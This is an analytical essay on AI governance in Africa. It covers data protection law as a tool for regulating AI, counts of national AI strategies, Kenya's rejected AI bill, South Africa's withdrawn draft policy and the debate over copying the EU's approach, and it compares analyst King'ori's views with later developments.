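Angola's regulator consulted on its draft from 17 March to 17 April 2025, according to CMS. On 30 June 2026 a UNESCO consultant said that the data protection law was still "being improved" and that elements on AI were being added, according to allAfrica's *Angola Is More Than 80% Prepared for Ethical Use of AI* (2026). No report of its adoption has appeared since. The data protection bill that Angola's parliament rejected that June was a separate proposal from the party UNITA about access to voters' data,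 as allAfrica's *Angola* (2026) shows.

Ghana's consultation closed on 28 November 2025, and FPF thought the bill could pass in 2026. Marfo's *Govt to introduce new Data Protection Bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that in March the communications minister still described the bill as under development. The Telecoms Chamber's *Ghana to Regulate AI and Deepfakes Under New Data Protection Bill* reports that a parliamentary committee urged the government to bring the bill to the floor without delay. The head of Ghana's regulator said at a lecture on 28 October that the 2012 Act was still under review, according to Graphic Online's *Ghana must protect its data sovereignty*.

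Six Ghanaian MPs have since proposed amendments of their own to the 2012 Act, according to The New Statesman's *Ghanaian MPs propose bill to restrict medical data transfers* (2026). They want to stop identifiable medical data from leaving the country without parliament's approval or strict local safeguards. The president had just turned down a $109 million American health aid package over data sovereignty. The amendments would make it harder to pool health data across borders for AI.

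### Is data protection law enough?

The practical argument for this approach is that the laws and regulators already exist. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Tsebee and Oloyede counted 39 African countries with data protection laws and 33 with an authority to enforce them.

Some authorities have used their powers on AI. Senegal's regulator refused to let a company monitor its staff with facial recognition and told it to record attendance in a less intrusive way, according to FPF. Kenya's regulator suspended Worldcoin's operations in 2023, according to the IAPP article. Senegal's regulator also advised financial firms in 2018 to build data protection into AI and online banking, and Mauritius's regulator issued a guide on health data and AI in 2020.

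These cases show that regulators can act before a country has an AI law. The two enforcement decisions were relatively easy, because they concerned the collection of face and iris data, which data protection law is designed to regulate. The Senegalese company had also applied for permission, so the regulator knew about the system before the company used it. But a regulator might hear about an automated loan refusal only if the applicant complained. It would then have to work out how the model had reached its decision, and none of these accounts describes a regulator doing that.

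AI can also do harm without using anyone's personal data. A farmer could lose a crop because of a bad AI forecast, or a chatbot could give dangerous medical advice to someone who had shared no personal information. King'ori told TechCabal that current data protection laws "really don't cover all aspects of digital governance", but she was speaking about digital governance as a whole and did not say which AI harms need a different law.

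FPF reports concerns in some national AI strategies that ADM clauses, which are narrow, may not be enough to deal with the harms of AI. It does not say outright that it shares these concerns, but its praise for Angola's additional rules suggests that it does.

King'ori is most direct about enforcement, telling TechCabal that "what has really been challenged is capacity among regulators" and that most of these institutions are still quite young. Faturoti and Juma (2025), in *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria*, also blame inconsistent enforcement on limited capacity, along with fragmented regulation and low public awareness. Angola's regulator would have to enforce the new AI chapter, but Pinto and Herrera Masó, in *Desafios actuais da protecção de dados pessoais em Angola*, say it lacks autonomy and has poor technology and few qualified staff.

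TechCabal says enforcement is picking up and cites two fines, neither of which was about AI. Nigeria fined the broadcaster MultiChoice 766 million naira (about $500,000) in July 2025, and Kenya fined a school that published pupils' photographs.

Weak enforcement is a poor argument for a standalone AI law, however, because that law would need to be enforced too. Oloyede and Adaramola warn that Angola's data protection agency and its proposed AI authority would both need to build expertise quickly and avoid disputes over who is responsible for what. Giving more money to an existing regulator is probably easier than starting a new one.

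Speed is a less convincing advantage of using data protection law to regulate AI. TechCabal says governments are using it partly because comprehensive AI laws are slow to develop. But when asked about AI in April 2023, Angola's regulator told the news agency ANGOP that it was already revising the country's data protection law. More than three years later, the revision was unfinished.

King'ori remains optimistic. She told TechCabal that African laws are "dynamic", and that they would be static if the continent were not moving in the right direction. But some of the changes reduce protection. Ghana's 2012 Act requires a minister's certificate for a national security exemption, and the new bill would remove that safeguard.

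## How her account compares with later strategies, draft laws and other analysts

Akana and King'ori compared national AI strategies in November 2024. Since then, Kenya and Nigeria have finished their strategies, Egypt has updated its own, a Kenyan senator has introduced an AI bill, and South Africa has published and then withdrawn a draft AI policy. King'ori argues or assumes that national approaches are converging on common themes, that fragmented rules remain a risk, and that AI-specific law is at an early stage in Africa. All three claims have held up fairly well, but the AU may deserve less credit for the convergence than she and Akana gave it.

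### How many countries have a strategy

The OECD's case study *AI governance in Africa* has the most recent count for the whole continent. Its table, current to April 2026, lists 17 countries that have adopted a strategy, fewer than a third of the AU's 55 members. Two earlier counts are lower. Munga and Quansah (2025), in *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found 15 national documents. *Sub-Saharan Africa*, a review by CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, counted 14 countries.

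| Source | Scope | Cut-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNTI | Sub-Saharan countries that adopted a strategy or policy from January 2022 | June 2025 | 14 |
| Munga and Quansah | Whole continent: 12 strategies and 3 policies | September 2025 | 15 |
| OECD | Whole continent: adopted strategies, including some policies | April 2026 | 17 |

Timing and geography explain part of the gap, and classification explains much of the rest. Munga and Quansah date Nigeria's strategy to 2024, when the government released a draft, while the OECD uses the final version of 2025. Updated strategies can also be counted twice. Zimbabwe appears in the OECD's table under both 2023 and 2026, so adding up the entries gives 18. Sources also differ on the date of Egypt's first strategy. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) gives 2019, the OECD gives 2020, and the AU gives 2021.

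The figure of 17 could be off by one or two. The OECD lists Lesotho among both the adopters and the countries still developing a strategy, and it omits Namibia, which Munga and Quansah say published one in early 2025. The total may also rise soon. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* that Gabon was still reviewing a draft in November 2026.

### What the newer strategies share

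Kenya launched its AI strategy for 2025–2030 in March 2025. It favours much the same sectors as the AU (health, farming, education and public services) and adds security and small businesses. Its seven intended outcomes cover infrastructure, data, research, skills, regulation, investment and ethics. The government lists the risks quite fully, including lost jobs, unequal access, foreign control of data and Kenya's own weak regulation, and recommends a response to each.

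Egypt is more selective about how it uses AI. Munga and Quansah report that it chooses uses by asking whether the technology is mature, whether society would benefit and whether the investment would pay off. Only the question about society leaves much room to consider risk. Egypt handles risk mainly through a separate National AI Governance Framework and its data protection authority. The government has also built Karnak, an Arabic language model that officials use to process documents.

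Nigeria took 13 months to finalise its draft strategy. According to CNTI, the draft called for AI that reflects Nigerian cultures and for systems whose decisions developers can explain. Nigeria has since developed Atlas, a model covering its three major languages and Nigerian-accented English. The OECD says Nigeria accepts that training the largest models may be a poor use of its money and instead concentrates on good data and specialised models.

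These cases and the wider surveys fit the themes that Akana and King'ori identified. Munga and Quansah found that agriculture, government and health were common priority sectors, and that every country treated governance and talent as essential. CNTI checked 17 proposals from sub-Saharan Africa for seven topics. Data protection and privacy came up most often, in 13 proposals, followed by bias and transparency with 11 each, and none addressed freedom of expression. This is decent support for King'ori's emphasis on data protection, although mentioning privacy takes a government little effort.

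It is less clear that countries are converging on the AU's strategy in particular. Yilma and Wodajo argue that the AU wrote it mainly to influence United Nations negotiations over the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. They cite a speech by the head of the AU Commission, who called the strategy and a companion text "advocacy instruments". In their account, most of the drafting took place in the few months before July 2024, and the strategy refers member states to foreign examples of best practice. It cites AI laws in the EU, Canada and the UK, though Canada had not passed its law and the UK had not formally introduced one.

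Yilma and Wodajo also summarise a study by Ogoh, Eke and Stahl, which found that AI governance in six North African countries was increasingly aligned with that of Europe and North America and out of step with the AU's more Africa-centred approach. CNTI, however, considers Ethiopia's and Lesotho's documents aligned with the AU's. So the convergence seems real, but much of it probably comes from governments reading the same foreign texts.

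### When different strategies become different laws

Differences between strategies matter more once governments turn them into law, and the draft laws so far differ considerably. Angola's bill would make developers pay for harm regardless of fault. Morocco's, drafted without an AI strategy in place, would create a new regulatory agency. Ethiopia's would define the regulatory powers of the Ethiopian AI Institute, which also develops and markets its own AI products.

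King'ori noticed a surplus of model texts in data protection, and the same may be happening with AI. African governments can already choose among the AU's strategy, its African Digital Compact, a roadmap from the AU's development agency, a blueprint from the Smart Africa alliance and a declaration that 49 countries endorsed in Kigali in April 2025. *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the East African Community had its own strategy before ministers in November 2026. A regional strategy could align its members' approaches to AI, or it could add another text for governments to choose from.

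Duplication can also occur within one government. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Egypt Begins OECD Work on a National AI Strategy* that Egypt's planning minister announced work with the OECD on a national AI strategy while the country was already carrying one out.

### Kenya's AI bill

Kenya offers the most detailed example of how far AI-specific law has come. Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill had its first reading on 2 April 2026. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), it would create an AI Commissioner to classify systems as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk. Using an unacceptable-risk system would be an offence unless regulations allowed it.

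Suppose a small company makes an app that examines photographs of maize leaves and recommends a pesticide. The bill treats systems in critical sectors, including agriculture, as high-risk, so the company would probably have to assess the app's risks and its effects on human rights before launch. It would also have to keep its datasets and documentation, be able to explain how the app reaches its recommendations, and disclose what it had done about bias. The commissioner would list the app on a public register. If the company launched without the risk assessment, it could be fined up to 5 million shillings (roughly $39,000), and a director who knew about the offence and failed to exercise due diligence could go to prison for up to two years.

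The other high-risk sectors include health, education, finance and public administration. These are largely the sectors in which Kenya's own strategy wants more AI.

The Senate's committee on information and communication technology rejected the bill in October. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reports that it found the penalties too harsh and the duties too heavy for a young industry. Ngugi also describes an AI Authority and fines linked to turnover, neither of which appears in Parliament's digest. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reports that the committee has recommended that the Senate not proceed until Kenya has a national AI policy. Kenya has had a strategy since 2025, but the committee evidently did not consider it a sufficient basis for legislation.

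This recommendation does not end the bill. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, a page on a Kenyan bill tracker, lists it at the second reading stage with no recorded vote. For now, the Data Protection Act of 2019 is the main law a Kenyan could use to challenge an automated decision, roughly as King'ori's work describes.

The situation is similar in other African countries. CNTI found no AI legislation in sub-Saharan Africa up to June 2025. A year later, Kenya and Ethiopia had draft laws, while Egypt and Nigeria were still considering theirs.

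### South Africa's withdrawn policy

South Africa has withdrawn its draft national AI policy. The cabinet approved the draft in March 2026, and the government published it on 10 April for two months of public comment. News24 then discovered that some of the academic journals cited in the draft did not exist, and the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on 26 April. He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) from SAnews, the government's news agency. The government formally withdrew the draft in the official gazette of 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

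According to Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, Malatsi now aims to submit a new draft to the cabinet by March 2027. The public will not see it until the cabinet approves it for comment, so a final policy will come later.

The fake references show that the ministry in charge of AI policy failed to make a basic check on its own document, which casts doubt on its ability to check AI systems. The policy's proposals may still have been good.

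The withdrawal also affected how others classify the country. The World Bank left South Africa off its map of economies with an AI strategy. In *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*, Whitehead (2026) calls this a direct consequence of the policy's collapse, but the policy was only ever a draft, so a strict count would have excluded it anyway. The OECD puts South Africa in a separate category because of a policy framework from 2024.

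### The case against copying Europe

In *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), an article carried by allAfrica, technology law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u argue against importing the EU's approach. They want African countries to have AI laws, but they object to how governments are writing them.

Other analysts start with implementation. Many African countries passed data protection laws but never set up a regulator, or set one up without enough money to do its job. Some never created or funded the bodies promised in their AI strategies. An AI law passed in these conditions could also go unenforced.

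Both the Kenyan and Ethiopian bills follow the EU in sorting AI systems by risk. Yilma and Mutung'u do not think this method is inherently wrong, but the EU designed its rules for well-funded regulators, mature digital markets and people who know their rights. They want governments to find out first how companies and public agencies use AI in Africa, who controls the data, who is harmed when a system fails and whose interests nobody protects. Content moderation software, for instance, performs poorly in African languages.

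The argument about implementation is the stronger one. It is harder to show that laws go unenforced *because* they are European. Yilma and Mutung'u say only that "perhaps" this is the reason. A regulator with ten staff would struggle to enforce a home-grown law too, and African authorities have used European-style data protection laws to stop facial recognition and iris scanning.

Kenya's bill only partly copies the EU's AI Act. It also lists agriculture as a high-risk area, requires assessments of a system's effect on jobs and sets prison terms, none of which the EU law does. The criminal penalties were among the committee's main complaints, so some of its objections were to provisions Kenya had added.

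Copying can make countries' laws more alike, an advantage that complicates this debate. A company that had prepared a risk assessment for Kenya could probably reuse much of it in Ethiopia. Ministers and officials who met in Kigali in 2025 wanted both harmonised policies across Africa and no "copy-pasting", according to Munga and Quansah. But King'ori's comparison of regional data protection texts had shown that a common source does not guarantee laws that work together.

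### Strategies before electricity

A more basic objection is that governments are writing AI strategies before they have met their earlier digital goals. Zambia's strategy, launched in November 2024, runs only to 2026 and sets objectives for its first 100 days, but reliable electricity and rural internet access will take much longer. Concentrating on AI may also draw attention away from older technologies that would help more people. On this view, governments should deal with AI's risks through existing rules, such as those on data and liability, and include AI in their general development plans.

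Defenders of a separate strategy usually argue that it lets ministries and investors know what the government wants and helps the government decide where to spend. Kenya's strategy also partly escapes the objection because much of it concerns the foundations. Williams (2026), in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*, reports that the government wants more than 100,000 km of optical fibre by 2027, along with data centres and computing platforms for training models locally. Kenya may not be able to pay for all of this.

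The OECD's case study describes the obstacles in more detail. It draws on a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 with officials from 12 African countries. They had trouble getting advanced chips, keeping skilled staff and finding money to maintain AI systems after the pilot stage. Government datasets were often incompatible, and ministries shared responsibility for AI with little coordination.

These problems combine in farming, which employs roughly 45–60% of the continent's workers. A good advisory app could help many people, but it needs soil maps and weather data that may exist only on paper, it has to work in the farmer's language, and few smallholders will pay for it. The OECD concludes that success depends more on good data and on advice that reaches farmers through people they trust than on having the most advanced model.

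The OECD thinks that strengthening existing laws is often more feasible than passing new ones, and that better enforcement may achieve more than new institutions. It sees no conflict between regulation and innovation, because clear rules reduce uncertainty for businesses. Kenya's senators saw more of a conflict. The OECD also favours stricter rules for higher risks, the same general approach that worries Yilma and Mutung'u when governments import it from Europe. A workshop is better evidence of what officials find difficult than of which remedies work.

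### King'ori's position on these arguments

King'ori is closest to the OECD. Both would build on data protection law and existing regulators, both see a lack of capacity as a central problem, and both want African countries to coordinate their rules on sharing data. King'ori writes as a lawyer, so she covers legal texts, data transfers and regulators' powers in much more depth than the OECD, and says much less about chips, electricity or who will pay for AI after a pilot ends.

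Like Yilma and Mutung'u, King'ori has criticised imported law and written repeatedly about underfunded regulators. But in her essay on privacy she also defended the imported data protection laws, and left open why governments had implemented them poorly. Her diagnosis is more cautious than theirs, but hardly contradicts it. She was writing about privacy law, and does not appear to have said whether African countries should adopt the EU's risk classes for AI.

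She also does not seem to have commented publicly on Kenya's AI bill or South Africa's withdrawn draft. Her closest comment on whether AI strategies are premature is in a post with Akana, where they welcomed the AU's plan for every member state to write a strategy. They did not discuss whether some states should fix their power supply first.
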